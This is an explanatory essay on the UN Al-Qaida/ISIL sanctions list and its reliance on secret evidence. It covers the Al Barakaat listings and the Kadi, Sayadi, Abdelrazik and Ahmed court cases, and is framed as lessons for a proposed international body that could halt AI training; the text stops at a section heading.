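# The UN Ombudsperson for terrorist sanctions based on secret evidence, and what an international AI halt body could copy

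## 1999–2005: How people were put on the UN terrorist list on evidence they could not see

The Ombudsperson to the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee is an independent reviewer at the United Nations. People and organisations on the UN's list of those linked to Al-Qaida or ISIL (also known as Islamic State) can ask the Ombudsperson to have their names removed. The Security Council created the post in December 2009, after a decade in which it had frozen the assets of hundreds of people based on intelligence that those people, and most governments, never saw. The Ombudsperson gathers what states are willing to disclose, hears the person concerned and recommends whether the name should stay on the list. Few international offices have had to work out how to review a decision fairly while part of the evidence stays secret. Newer proposals for an international body that could halt the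 training of certain AI systems raise a similar problem, since that body might also have to act on intelligence or company secrets it could not publish.

The problem the Ombudsperson was meant to solve arose between 1999 and 2005, when the UN Security Council turned sanctions against the Taliban into a worldwide list of individuals.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats and can veto resolutions, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council decide that a situation threatens international peace and choose how to respond, up to armed force. Article 41 covers the steps short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport and diplomatic relations. All UN members must carry out these decisions, and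 under Article 103 that duty overrides conflicting obligations under other treaties.

In the 1990s the Council used this power against whole countries. The embargo on Iraq, the most notorious case, caused ordinary people so much hardship that governments began to look for narrower tools. Switzerland hosted meetings on targeted financial sanctions in 1998 and 1999, Germany followed with meetings on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden later ran a conference process on how to make the new sanctions work. According to the Swiss government's *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures* (2025), nobody at the outset considered due process for the individuals these sanctions would target.

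A person on the List faces an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The travel ban obliges states to refuse the person entry or transit, though no state has to shut out its own nationals. The arms embargo forbids anyone to supply the person with weapons, military equipment or training, which matters little to an ordinary civilian. The freeze has the most serious effect. Every bank, employer and private person must withhold money and other resources from the listed person, who still owns the property but cannot use it while listed. *The UN Security Council Al-Qaida and Taliban Sanctions Committee*, a legal article, opens with a man whom a court had acquitted of aiding and abetting murder, but who never received the compensation he was due for wrongful imprisonment because his name was on a UN list.

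The early resolutions contained no explicit exception for food, rent or lawyers' fees. The Council added one in resolution 1452, in December 2002.

The Security Council regards an asset freeze as an administrative precaution rather than a conviction, and so as not requiring the safeguards of a criminal trial. Iain Cameron (2006), a legal scholar who studied whether the sanctions met European human rights standards, pointed out that no international legal mechanism existed to check whether the information behind a listing was accurate, or whether the measures were necessary and proportionate. A second article by Cameron, in Swedish, adds that states must also make it a crime for others to transfer money to listed people, which gives the measure a criminal side. How much protection a listed person deserves depends largely on whether one sees the freeze as a precaution or a penalty, and the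 two are hard to tell apart when the freeze has no end date.

### From one regime to a worldwide list

In August 1998 Al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, was living under the protection of the Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan. On 15 October 1999 the Council unanimously passed resolution 1267, which told the Taliban to surrender him or face a freeze of their funds and a ban on their flights. It also set up the Committee to oversee these measures. The measures took effect only after thirty days, and the Taliban and Al-Qaida used that time to bring money home from banks in Britain and Germany, according to the *Al-Barakaat Case Study*, a staff paper of the US 9/11 Commission.

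Resolution 1333, of 19 December 2000, extended the freeze to bin Laden and people associated with him, and gave the Committee the job of keeping a list of them. The Taliban had lost power by the time the Council adopted resolution 1390, on 16 January 2002, but the Council kept the sanctions. It removed their link to Afghan territory and their time limit, and added a travel ban. Measures designed to put pressure on a government now applied indefinitely to individuals anywhere in the world.

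All fifteen Council members sit on the Committee, as the Swedish government's *Terrorism sanctions* records, and they decide by consensus. In practice, a designating state proposed a name, and it went on the List if no other member objected within 48 hours. The Independent reported, when the List had 154 names, that most had come from the United States and that no member had objected.

By August 2002 the list had 260 names. Dilshika Jayamaha (2002) wrote in *US requests paring down of UN sanctions list*, an Associated Press report, that Washington had supplied the vast majority and had been criticized for not explaining its criteria or how to appeal. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that, as of early 2002, the United States had suggested every UN designation. After its initial surge, the list grew more slowly, and Magnusson (2008), in *Targeted Sanctions and Accountability of the United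 Nations’ Security Council*, counted 489 names on 30 September 2007.

### What states showed, and why they held back the rest

Cameron explained that because the Committee worked by consensus, a country proposing a listing did not usually show the other members its evidence. According to the legal study *United Nations Security Council, Terrorism and the Rule of Law*, members gave no reasons for their votes, and the Committee as a whole owed none to anyone outside it. A government without a seat on the Council could plead for its citizen through diplomatic channels, but had no access to the information it was arguing against. The listed person was in an even weaker position. Abdullahi Farah, who ran a money-transfer business in Minneapolis, learned of his designation when armed agents entered his office and sealed the door.

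Some of the states' reasons for withholding evidence were good. Intelligence about terrorist finance often comes from a handful of people close to the target. The 9/11 Commission's staff described two FBI informants who travelled to East Africa and claimed direct contact with the managers of a suspect company. A summary of their reports precise enough for the managers to rebut might also have revealed who the informants were. The staff also noted that an American agent who wanted bank records from abroad had to explain why, which could mean giving sensitive information to a government that might pass it on. A foreign intelligence service that finds its material in another country's press release will presumably share less next time.

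Advance warning also gives people time to move their money before it is frozen. The thirty days' grace in resolution 1267 had shown this, so nobody who wanted the sanctions to work would have allowed another grace period.

These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. Surprise is no longer needed once the bank has blocked the account. Protecting an informant may require a state to withhold a name, a date or a place, but rarely the accusation itself. None of the arguments justifies withholding the evidence from members of the Committee, who were supposed to be deciding the matter. They went without it largely because of a difference in legal traditions. In the United States the power to designate derives from the president's power to wage war on foreign enemies, and judges defer heavily to it. Other countries treated designation as close to a judicial act, in which the accused may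 answer the charge and the evidence must at least be good enough to win a civil lawsuit. The Committee had adopted the American practice without ever deciding which tradition it meant to follow.

The Council later required states to supply reasons that it could publish, but a current entry still tells the reader little. On 30 March 2026 the Committee listed Hamidah Nabaggala, a Ugandan woman. The entry, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry* (2026), gives her identifying details and alleges in one sentence that she mediates in financing channels for ISIL in Central Africa, faces a charge of financing a 2021 bombing in Kampala, and tried to coerce her three children in order to send them to ISIL camps. The Committee's website carries a separate narrative summary. The entry does not show which state proposed her, whether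 the first allegation rests on bank records or an informant, or how well any of the allegations would hold up under questioning. When the Committee amended the entry in July 2026, the notice showed two dates of birth seven years apart.

Entries from 2001 could contain even less information. The Committee listed Abbas Abdi Ali on 9 November 2001. The United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Eight Individuals from Its Sanctions List* reproduces his entry, which a decade later still had no date or place of birth, nationality, passport or address. He had reportedly died in 2004, and the Committee removed him from the list in 2012.

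### The Al Barakaat listings

That same day in November 2001 the Committee made the listings that caused the most dispute about its methods. Somalia's government had collapsed in about 1991 and the country had no banking system, so Somalis abroad needed another way to send money to their families. Al Barakaat, which Ahmed Nur Ali Jumale had founded in 1985, was the largest company providing this service, with more than 180 offices in 40 countries. A customer paid cash at an office in Minneapolis, for example. That office sent a message to a counterpart in Somalia, which paid the recipient, and the offices settled up later in bulk through accounts at a bank in Dubai. The network was also the UN's main way of moving money for relief work in Somalia.

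The arrangement made the company look suspicious and made it hard to investigate. American banks filed hundreds of reports about large cash deposits that went straight to a single account in the United Arab Emirates. The FBI opened a money-laundering case in May 1997 but closed it in August 1998 because agents could not establish an underlying crime or the purpose of the transfers. Intelligence reports alleged that bin Laden had put up money to start the firm, and that it passed funds to Al-Itihaad Al-Islamiya, a Somali Islamist group. Much of this was hearsay. Some sources were repeating what they called common knowledge among Somalis, and an American embassy that forwarded two of the more detailed accounts warned that the informants might be trying to discredit a rival.

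After the September 11 attacks, the White House and the Treasury wanted a major public designation every four weeks. Analysts at the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) began investigating Al Barakaat about two weeks after the attacks and won preliminary approval to designate it almost at once with a one-page memo. They did not know that they had received only about half of the relevant intelligence, because their retrieval system was archaic. FBI field offices and naval intelligence asked for a delay of 60 or 90 days to finish their own inquiries, and the analysts also wanted more time, but OFAC's managers refused.

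The analysts' superiors told them that evidence against the main company was enough to designate every branch. To justify closing a particular office, they needed only to find it in a commercial directory or on a list of branches from a raid in Norway. The Justice Department approved this method. So even if every report about Jumale had been true, the only case against an individual branch manager was that he managed a branch.

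On 7 November 2001 federal agents raided eight Al Barakaat offices in the United States. President Bush described Jumale as a friend and supporter of bin Laden, and Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill later estimated that $25 million a year went from the network to terrorist operations. Two days after the raids the Committee put Al Barakaat's companies on the List, including the Al Barakaat International Foundation in Spånga, a suburb of Stockholm. It also listed three Swedish citizens born in Somalia: Abdirisak Aden, Abdi Abdulaziz Ali and Ahmed Ali Yusuf.

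The listings also harmed many people who were not named. Farah's frozen accounts held about $298,000 that belonged to his customers, many of whom did not believe his explanation of where it had gone. The UN estimated that the freeze cut remittances to Somalia by half. Garad Nor, another Minneapolis remitter, who appeared on the List as Garad Jama, could not legally take part in any financial transaction. For five months, until OFAC gave him a licence to draw living expenses, he could not legally buy food.

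### Sweden's protest and three removals

The Committee listed the three men without consulting the Swedish government or police, but Sweden still froze their accounts within days. Flamman, a Swedish left-wing weekly, reported that Yusuf had come to Sweden at eighteen, helped found the Swedish branch, and was caught up in the listing as its authorised signatory. Aden said his family was living on his wife's student grants and donations. According to the Council of Europe, the families could claim social assistance, but their housing benefits stayed frozen.

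At first neither the prime minister, Göran Persson, nor the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, reacted to the listing of the three Swedes. According to *USA puts three Swedish citizens on UN terrorist list*, by the European civil liberties group Statewatch, the government asked Washington for its evidence after a public outcry. American officials replied that they did not have to show any, but then sent some. The Swedish Security Police analysed it and concluded that it had no substance.

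Sweden then challenged the procedure itself. Anders Kruse, the head of the foreign ministry's legal department, asked the Committee to restart the List from scratch. "How do we know what is behind each decision", he told The Independent. His government also wanted the Council to apply a criminal standard of evidence before it listed anyone. The State Department instructed its diplomats to urge every Council member "in the strongest terms" to oppose this, since such a rule might have emptied the List. The American objection had some force, because intelligence seldom meets a criminal standard and a rule written to help three branch officials could also have released the funds of real Al-Qaida financiers. But it also implied that almost none of the listings rested on evidence fit for a court.

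Other governments also pressed for changes to the List. Canada wanted its citizen Liban Hussein taken off, and the Committee removed him on 8 July 2002 (United Nations, *1267 Committee Approves Deletion of Individual's Name from List*, 2002). France had raised the Swedes' names in an initiative to review the List (International Enforcement Law Reporter, *Swedish Government Requests Review of 3 Somali Swedes on U.S. Terrorist List*). Lawsuits by Farah and Nor added to the pressure. Neither the UN nor OFAC had a delisting procedure, so in the spring of 2002 Jimmy Gurulé, a Treasury under secretary, went to New York to propose one. Petitioners would be required to attest that they had cut their links with the tainted organisation and promise to avoid such groups in future.

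OFAC's analysts now had to show that each individual had taken part in funding terrorism. The 9/11 Commission's staff reported that there was no such evidence, although the analysts complained that the FBI had kept records from them.

On 22 August 2002 the United States asked the Committee to remove Aden, Ali, Nor and three American companies. The Committee did so four days later (United Nations, *1267 Committee Approves Deletion of Three Individuals and Three Entities*, 2002). Gurulé called the men "unwitting" participants and insisted that the network had supported bin Laden. When reporters asked the American ambassador, John Negroponte, whether the cases gave him qualms about listing people, he said they did not.

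Yusuf waited four years longer. He too signed the pledge, according to his lawyer, though he later told Flamman that its terms, which barred signatories from any dealings with Al Barakaat, violated freedom of association. Export Law Blog quotes American officials as saying there were "unresolved questions" about him. The 9/11 Commission's staff wrote that he had made false statements to investigators and on his application for removal. He may well have done so, but that is different from financing terrorism. The Committee removed him on 24 August 2006, while his appeal was pending before the European Court of Justice.

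Gurulé's pledge was an odd thing to ask of people who said they had been wrongly accused. Anyone who declares a link severed admits to having had one, so the pledge offered a way off the List without any finding that the listing had been a mistake. Because Nor swore that he had never been associated with the company, he avoided that admission.

### What the investigators found

American investigators tested the allegations after the freeze. Teams travelled to the United Arab Emirates twice, in the months after the raids and again in March 2002, with the full cooperation of the authorities there. On the second trip they interviewed 23 people, including Jumale, and reviewed about two million pages of records. The FBI agent who led the bureau's side had already noticed that the designation package did not match the documents. The package placed Jumale in Afghanistan with bin Laden during the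 war against the Soviet Union, but his passport and other papers did not support this, and the claim proved wrong. O'Neill had said that Al Barakaat's companies were passing on $25 million a year, but their combined profits were about $700,000 a year.

The team found no direct evidence of any real link between Al Barakaat and terrorism. It did find some large transfers that went through a Kuwaiti charity official's account and were withdrawn in cash. Jumale could not adequately explain them, and the agents could draw no conclusion from them. In Minneapolis, hundreds of hours of criminal investigation led to one charge, against a customer, for minor welfare fraud.

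OFAC's analysts rejected the FBI's conclusion. They argued that the bureau had misunderstood the case and ignored intelligence, that there was at least credible evidence of money laundering, and that files from the seized computers remained unread. The dispute never reached a neutral judge, and neither agency was still investigating by the time the 9/11 Commission's staff wrote about it. Their account is a chapter of the Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, which does not necessarily reflect the commissioners' own views. A footnote reports that intelligence agencies had since dropped the sources behind much of the reporting on Al Barakaat and Al-Qaida because they feared fabrication, which considerably weakens OFAC's position.

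Some of Al Barakaat's customers, and perhaps some of its managers, may have been guilty. But the record shows that the United States proposed listing named individuals, and fourteen other governments agreed, when nobody had evidence against those individuals personally. Haste caused this failure, and secrecy kept anyone outside the US government from noticing it until an influential ally insisted on examining the case.

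### Notice, hearing and review

Critics of the List repeatedly made the same complaints, all of which apply to the Al Barakaat case. One was the lack of notice. Farah and Nor's lawyer phoned OFAC for months without getting a call back, and nobody told his clients what the freeze was based on. The argument for surprise applies only to the day of the freeze and cannot justify the months of silence that followed.

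None of the three Swedes ever saw concrete evidence or had the chance to defend himself in court, as The Local's *EU court exonerates Somali-born Swedes* (2008) reported. Fairness aside, this made the listings less accurate. If someone had asked Jumale about the Afghanistan claim first, he could have answered it with his passport.

The hardest complaint to answer was that nobody independent reviewed the listings. The designating state sat on the Committee, which decided by consensus, so that state could also block removal. The quick decision of August 2002 is better evidence of this than the delays, because the Committee needed only four days once the United States changed its mind. The nearest thing to an outside check had come from the Swedish Security Police, who read the American file and found nothing in it. They got the file only because the United States chose to send it to a friendly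 government, and their opinion was not binding.

Sweden never claimed a right to ignore the List. Malin Pahlmblad's 2010 thesis on the case, *Regaining the Democratic Soul?*, found that the Swedish government criticised the sanctions strongly but applied them loyally. The listings had legal force but were losing legitimacy, the acceptance by courts, governments and the public that they deserve to be obeyed. The Committee needs this acceptance because it has no agents of its own and relies on national ministries, banks and judges to block accounts and stop travellers.

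Fredrik Stenhammar, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argued in the Swedish Research Council's *Legal to freeze assets of UN blacklisted persons in Sweden* (2008) that freezing the three men's assets broke no rule of international law, and that the critics were undermining the legitimacy of UN sanctions. He may have been right about the law. But some American officials had worried in 2001 that a run of false designations would make it harder to persuade other countries to act against real terrorist groups, and the 9/11 Commission's staff concluded that the Al Barakaat designations had had that effect. On that evidence, the listings had begun to damage the legitimacy of the sanctions some years before legal scholars criticized them. Yusuf and the Spånga foundation took their complaint to the courts of the European Union, as did Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the Committee had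 listed in October 2001.

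## 2005–2010: Courts rule against listings they cannot review

Kadi, Yusuf and the Spånga foundation sued over the European regulation that froze their money, because no court has jurisdiction over a private person's claim against the Security Council. The European Union applied the UN freeze on behalf of all its member states. Whenever the Committee published a name, the European Commission, the EU's executive, copied it into an annex to the regulation, and every bank in the EU had to block the account. The Committee published Kadi's name on 17 October 2001, and the Commission, which had no power to check the facts, copied it two days later.

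### Two duties that conflict

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and Article 48 extends this duty to what they do through other international organisations. Article 103 ranks the duty above obligations under "any other international agreement". For a European government, the other agreement was usually the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing and an effective remedy. Most states have accepted similar obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

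If a judge in Stockholm had ordered the foundation's money returned because nobody had shown the foundation any evidence, Sweden would have had to either break Article 25 by complying or defy its own courts by refusing. Had it refused, it could have pleaded Article 103 against any complaint under the human rights treaties. Only the Committee could have ended the conflict, by taking the foundation's name off the List.

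The International Court of Justice had already applied Article 103 to a Council resolution, at least provisionally. In 1992 Libya argued that a treaty on aircraft sabotage protected it from demands to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. The judges held that both sides had to carry out the Council's decision and that this duty, on the face of it, overrode the treaty.

There were two possible ways around Article 103. The first relied on Article 24 of the Charter, which requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes. These include promoting human rights, so a resolution that flouted them might not bind anyone. The European Commission accepted this in principle, but thought that a court outside the UN could rule that way only if the breach was flagrant, and it denied that the listings came close. The second relied on the wording of Article 103, which ranks the Charter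 above other treaties but does not mention constitutions. A judge who applies a national constitution therefore does not contradict Article 103, although the state may still end up breaching its obligations to the UN.

### The 2005 rulings

On 21 September 2005 the EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance, ruled against Kadi in one case and against Yusuf and the foundation in another. In *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the judges reasoned that the UN Charter does not bind the EU directly, because the EU does not belong to the UN. But the EU's members had joined the UN first, and had then given the EU powers they needed to obey the Security Council. The judges concluded that the EU had to use those powers in a way that let its members comply.

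The resolutions left the EU no choice about whose assets to freeze, so testing the regulation against European fundamental rights would have meant testing the resolution behind it. The judges held that they had no authority to do so. States had entrusted the Security Council with the political judgment of who threatens international peace.

The judges made one exception, for peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), which are rules that no state may set aside, even by treaty, such as the bans on genocide and torture. They said that if a Council resolution broke such a rule, "however improbable that may be", it would bind neither the UN's members nor the EU. They checked the freeze against this standard and found no violation.

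The judges reasoned that only an arbitrary deprivation of property would breach a peremptory norm. The freeze was temporary, it served a vital purpose, states could release money for food and rent, and the Council reconsidered the whole regime every twelve to eighteen months. The judges also found no peremptory rule that entitles someone to a hearing before a freeze, or to see the evidence if the Committee thinks that disclosure would endanger security. A listed person could ask his government to take up his case. The judges conceded that Kadi had no judicial remedy against the Committee's findings, because the Council had not set up an independent court to hear such cases. But they held that this did not breach a peremptory norm either, and that the chance to have the Committee reconsider was a reasonable substitute.

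This last step is the weakest, because the body that would reconsider the decision was the one that had made it. The periodic review covered the sanctions regime as a whole and did not have to examine any individual name. Kadi's assets had already been frozen for almost four years. Eckes objected in *Judicial Review of European Anti‐Terrorism Measures* that the court had reduced its jurisdiction to a basic check. She also disputed the EU's power to freeze private people's assets at all. The treaty articles on sanctions covered measures against "third countries", and after the Taliban fell there was no country to sanction. The judges had filled the gap by also relying on the treaty's residual power for unforeseen needs.

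Governments objected to the exception for peremptory norms, while Kadi objected to the rest of the ruling. Britain, which had supported the regulation, appealed against the exception. Together with France and the Netherlands, it argued that the rights to property and a fair hearing allow exceptions, and so cannot be peremptory norms, which allow none. The governments added that if European judges had no authority over the Security Council, they could not review its resolutions for breaches of peremptory norms either. Kadi's lawyers pointed to the same inconsistency to argue for more review. Both sides had a point, since the judges never explained why they had authority over a resolution for one purpose but not for others.

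### The 2008 Kadi judgment

Kadi and the foundation appealed, and Yusuf withdrew from the case. On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the 2005 rulings. The judgment, reprinted in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), depends on a single choice about what the judges were reviewing.

The lower court had treated the regulation as, in effect, the Security Council's resolution, but the Court of Justice treated it as an ordinary European law that had to respect fundamental rights to be valid. It regarded the EU treaties as a constitutional charter that no international agreement could override. One article of the treaties did protect agreements that the member states had made earlier, including the UN Charter. But the judges held that this article could never displace the EU's founding principles, which included the right to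 have a court check EU measures against fundamental rights. Even if the UN Charter were binding within EU law, it would rank above ordinary EU legislation but below those principles.

On this reasoning the Court could annul the regulation without formally defying the Security Council. It declined to review the resolution, even for breaches of peremptory norms, so in one respect it claimed less power than the lower court had. It stated that its ruling would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. It also noted that the Charter leaves each member free to choose how to implement the Council's decisions under its own legal system, so a European court could fault the European method without telling states to disobey the Council.

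Several governments had urged the Court to follow the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which had recently refused to hear complaints about UN-authorised operations in Kosovo. The judges thought Kadi's case was different because the freeze on his assets was an EU act, applied in the EU by its member states. The Strasbourg court had attributed the acts in Kosovo to the UN, and they had taken place outside the territory of the states being sued.

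The distinction holds in law but is less convincing in practice, because states could choose how to carry out the listing but could not leave Kadi out. If the EU freeze had lapsed, every member state would have had to freeze his assets under national law or breach the UN Charter, and each national freeze would have been open to the same objection in a national court. The ruling therefore made the Security Council's order hard to carry out in Europe, even though the Court had upheld the Council's authority.

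The judges' demands were modest. They accepted that the EU could not warn people or hear them before freezing their money, because the measure depends on surprise. They also accepted that security, or relations with other countries, might justify keeping some evidence from the person concerned. But they required the EU to tell him the grounds as far as possible, either when it listed him or as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and decide whether to sue. A claim of national security could not rule out court review altogether. Judges would need "techniques" that protected the sources of intelligence and still gave the individual a measure of justice. They took this idea from a Strasbourg judgment of 1996, *Chahal v United Kingdom*, but did not say what the techniques were.

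The EU had met none of these requirements. In nearly seven years its governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, had given Kadi and the foundation no evidence. They had given the Court none either, arguing that European judges could not examine it. The judges concluded that they could not carry out any review, and that this itself breached the right to an effective remedy. They found that freezing the assets of Al-Qaida's associates was not disproportionate in itself, but that freezing Kadi's for so long without letting him put his case unjustifiably restricted his property rights.

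The Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and the foundation, but kept it in force against them for up to three months. An immediate annulment might have let them move their money out of reach before the EU could adopt a lawful replacement. The judges had no evidence on whether the freeze was justified on the merits, and they added that it might still prove to be.

They had given the EU three months to produce something it probably did not have. The lower court had accurately said in 2005 that the EU institutions could not investigate, could not check the Committee's facts and had no discretion over the result. The designating state held the evidence, and neither it nor the Committee answered to a European court.

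### Sayadi and Vinck: a state that could not undo its own proposal

Seven weeks after the Kadi judgment, the UN Human Rights Committee ruled on the case of Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple with four children (*Communication No. 1472/2006*, 2008). The Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the sanctions Committee, is a panel of independent experts that hears individuals' complaints under the Covenant. Governments do not treat its findings as binding in the way a court's judgment is.

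The couple ran the European branch of the Global Relief Foundation, an American charity that the Committee had listed in October 2002. Belgian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into them on 3 September 2002. On 19 November, while it was still under way, Belgium gave their names to the Committee, which listed them in January 2003. They could not travel, and Sayadi lost his job and had to turn down another with the Red Crescent in Qatar.

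In February 2005 a Brussels court ordered Belgium, which had proposed the couple for the List, to ask for their removal or pay a fine of €250 for each day's delay. Belgium complied within weeks, but other members of the Committee objected within the 48 hours allowed, and the couple stayed on the List. In December 2005 a judge closed the criminal case without charges. Belgium asked again in April 2006, but the couple were still listed when the experts gave their decision in October 2008.

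Belgium defended itself with Article 103. It said the Committee expected states to list the main figures in any listed charity, so it had been obliged to send the names, and a state cannot be liable for obeying a superior duty. The experts replied that they could examine what Belgium had done, whatever the origin of the measure. They noted that other countries where the charity had offices had not sent in the names of its staff, and that Belgium had acted before the couple could speak and before its investigation had produced anything. They reasoned that once the case had collapsed and Belgium was asking for the couple's removal from the list, it could no longer maintain that the travel ban was necessary for security. The experts found that Belgium had violated the couple's freedom of movement and their protection against unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation.

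They rejected the rest of the complaint. The freeze had serious consequences but was not a criminal charge, so the guarantees of a criminal trial did not apply. They also found that the couple had received an effective remedy "within the limits of the jurisdiction" of Belgium, because a court had ordered their government to act and it had done so. It is odd to call that remedy effective when it had changed nothing, but it is hard to see what else a Belgian judge could have ordered.

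Two members disagreed with the outcome. Ruth Wedgwood, an American, thought the complaint was really against the Security Council, and that the experts could not use a claim against Belgium to rewrite the Charter. Ivan Shearer, an Australian, thought it unreasonable to expect Belgium to wait more than three years for its prosecutors to finish when the danger might be imminent. Yuji Iwasawa agreed with the majority but criticized his colleagues for avoiding Article 103. He saw no conflict to resolve, because Belgium could have complied with the resolutions without sending the names so soon. Sir Nigel Rodley, who had first thought the case inadmissible, reached a similar view. He proposed that readers of a resolution should presume that the Council did not intend to violate human rights, and that any departure from those rights should be the minimum necessary. He thought this minimum would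 shrink with time, and he could not see why, seven years after the September 11 attacks, the Council had no procedure for an impartial and independent assessment of the facts.

Milanovic (2009), in *The human rights committee's views in Sayadi v. Belgium*, called the decision a missed opportunity. It helped people whose own government had proposed them for the List, but not someone like Kadi, whose name the EU had only copied from it. The Sanctions Committee removed the couple from the List in July 2009. The following year the UN Human Rights Committee regretted that Belgium could not say whether they might receive compensation.

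### Abdelrazik: a citizen stranded in an embassy

Abousfian Abdelrazik fled Sudan in 1990 and became a Canadian citizen in 1995. In Montreal he knew Ahmed Ressam, who was later convicted of plotting to blow up Los Angeles airport, and he testified for the prosecution at Ressam's trial. In March 2003 he returned to Sudan to visit his sick mother. The Sudanese authorities detained him twice without charge, for about twenty months in all, and he says they tortured him. Between the two detentions, Sudan's justice ministry cleared him in writing of any link with Al-Qaida.

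The United States designated Abdelrazik on 20 July 2006, the day of his second release, and the Committee put him on the List eleven days later. According to the Federal Court of Canada's *Abdelrazik v. Canada (Minister of Foreign Affairs)* (2009), nobody had disclosed which state proposed him, although the judge, Russel Zinn, thought it reasonable to infer that it was the United States. In November 2007 the Canadian intelligence service and the federal police told the government that they had no current and substantial information against him. Canada forwarded his request for removal to the Committee, which refused it on 21 December without giving reasons. From April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum. The Committee cleared the government to give him up to $400 worth of necessities a month and to lend him $100.

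Canada had repeatedly promised him an emergency passport once he could arrange a way home. He booked a flight for 3 April 2009, but two hours before departure the foreign minister refused to issue the passport, according to the headnote to the Federal Court of Canada judgment. The government's lawyers argued that the UN travel ban, and not anything Canada had done, prevented his return.

On 4 June Zinn ruled for Abdelrazik. Canadian citizens have a constitutional right to enter their country, and the UN ban does not require a state to turn away its own nationals, so the Charter of the United Nations and the Canadian constitution did not conflict. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Court Orders Canadian Government to Bring Abdelrazik Home* (2009) reported his finding that the minister's refusal was the only reason Abdelrazik was still in Khartoum. Zinn ordered the government to bring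 him back and kept control of the case to make sure it did. The government gave way later that month.

Zinn also agreed with those who regarded the Committee's regime as "a denial of basic legal remedies". *Judicial review of Security Council*, a 2009 blog post, singled out this passage, and lawyers have quoted it widely since, but the result did not depend on it. Abdelrazik won because the travel ban allowed him to return home. His assets remained frozen because the judge had no power over the List.

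### Ahmed: a question for Parliament

Britain implemented the UN sanctions through orders that ministers made without a vote in Parliament, under a short Act of 1946 that let them carry out Security Council decisions. One 2006 order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another that year automatically froze the assets of everyone on the List. Several men subject to these orders challenged them, including Mohammed al-Ghabra, who was subject to both. Their case, *HM Treasury v Ahmed*, was the first appeal that the new UK Supreme Court (2010) heard. MacDonald (2010), in *Case Comment*, noted that the court had chosen it for its constitutional significance.

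On 27 January 2010 the judges unanimously struck down the first order and, by six votes to one, the part of the second that applied to people on the List, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) reported. A freeze on these terms was a grave interference with a person's life, and the second order left those it named with no access to a court. Lord Hope, who gave the leading judgment, concluded from the history of the 1946 Act that Parliament had not meant to give ministers such a power. TheCourt.ca's *HMT v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed (UKSC)*, a Canadian commentary, took the ruling to mean that only Parliament could authorise measures this severe.

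The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend its ruling while the government prepared new legislation. The Court of Justice had given the EU three months in similar circumstances, but the UK court refused on 4 February. It reasoned that the asset-freezing orders had never been valid and that a suspension would encourage banks to believe otherwise. The court said it would not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment".

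Within a week, Parliament passed the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act, which became law on 10 February and treated the Treasury's general terrorism orders as valid until the end of the year. A permanent Act replaced it in December and gave people designated by the Treasury a right of appeal to a court. The victory changed less for those on the List, because the EU regulation applied directly in Britain and still froze their assets.

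The judges in *Ahmed* therefore said little about whether the Council's listings were fair. They had decided which British institution could impose them, and Parliament could fix that defect by majority vote in a few days, as it did for the general orders. The ruling still mattered to the Council because a permanent member had lost in its own highest court, on the ground that its ministers had given people on the List no chance to be heard by a judge.

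### The case for deference

By early 2010 the 2005 rulings looked like an outlier, but the reasons for deferring to the Council are better than that record suggests. A freeze works only if it applies everywhere, because otherwise money can be moved to a country that doesn't enforce it. If every constitutional court applied its own standards, the List would have different effects in each country. The Court of Justice had similarly argued that the EU needed a common regulation because separate national freezes would have disrupted the movement of capital. Belgium pointed out that even if it stopped applying the sanctions to Sayadi and Vinck, every other state would still have to enforce the travel ban.

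States also need to know that they will not suffer for cooperating. Belgium cited a UN body that had worked on collective security and thought it important that governments not incur legal liability for carrying out UN measures. A government that expects to lose in court may carry out fewer of them, or wait to see what others do. Wedgwood added that the sanctions exist to protect people from mass murder, and that the right to life is also a human right.

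The risk to intelligence is perhaps the most serious of these concerns. An agency that fears disclosure in a foreign court will stop sharing its files, and the court will then have to decide without them. If judges annul a freeze because they have seen no evidence, they may release the funds of someone who does finance terrorism. Judges in the United States have been more willing to trust the executive. When Kadi sued there, according to the Charity & Security Network, a federal court held that the evidence gave the Treasury sufficient "reason to believe" that he had supported terrorists or people associated with them.

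Speed is needed only for the first freeze. The other arguments are stronger against review by dozens of national courts than against a single review at the UN, where one decision would apply everywhere and an independent person could read the file securely. The lower court itself noted in 2005 that the Council had created no such reviewer.

The Commission had argued that European courts should hold back as long as listed people had an acceptable chance to be heard within the UN. The Court of Justice examined the UN procedure in 2008. Listed people could by then write to the UN directly, but they could not take part in the Committee's procedure or have a lawyer represent them there. Any member of the Committee could veto their removal, and the Committee did not have to give them evidence or reasons. The Court said that the existence of this procedure could not give the regulation general immunity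 from review, "for clearly" it did not offer the guarantees of judicial protection. The judges did not say whether a better procedure would earn deference. A diplomat could read the ruling as an invitation to build one, while others could read it as a flat refusal, since hardly any procedure run by the Security Council would amount to a court.

### The EU relists Kadi

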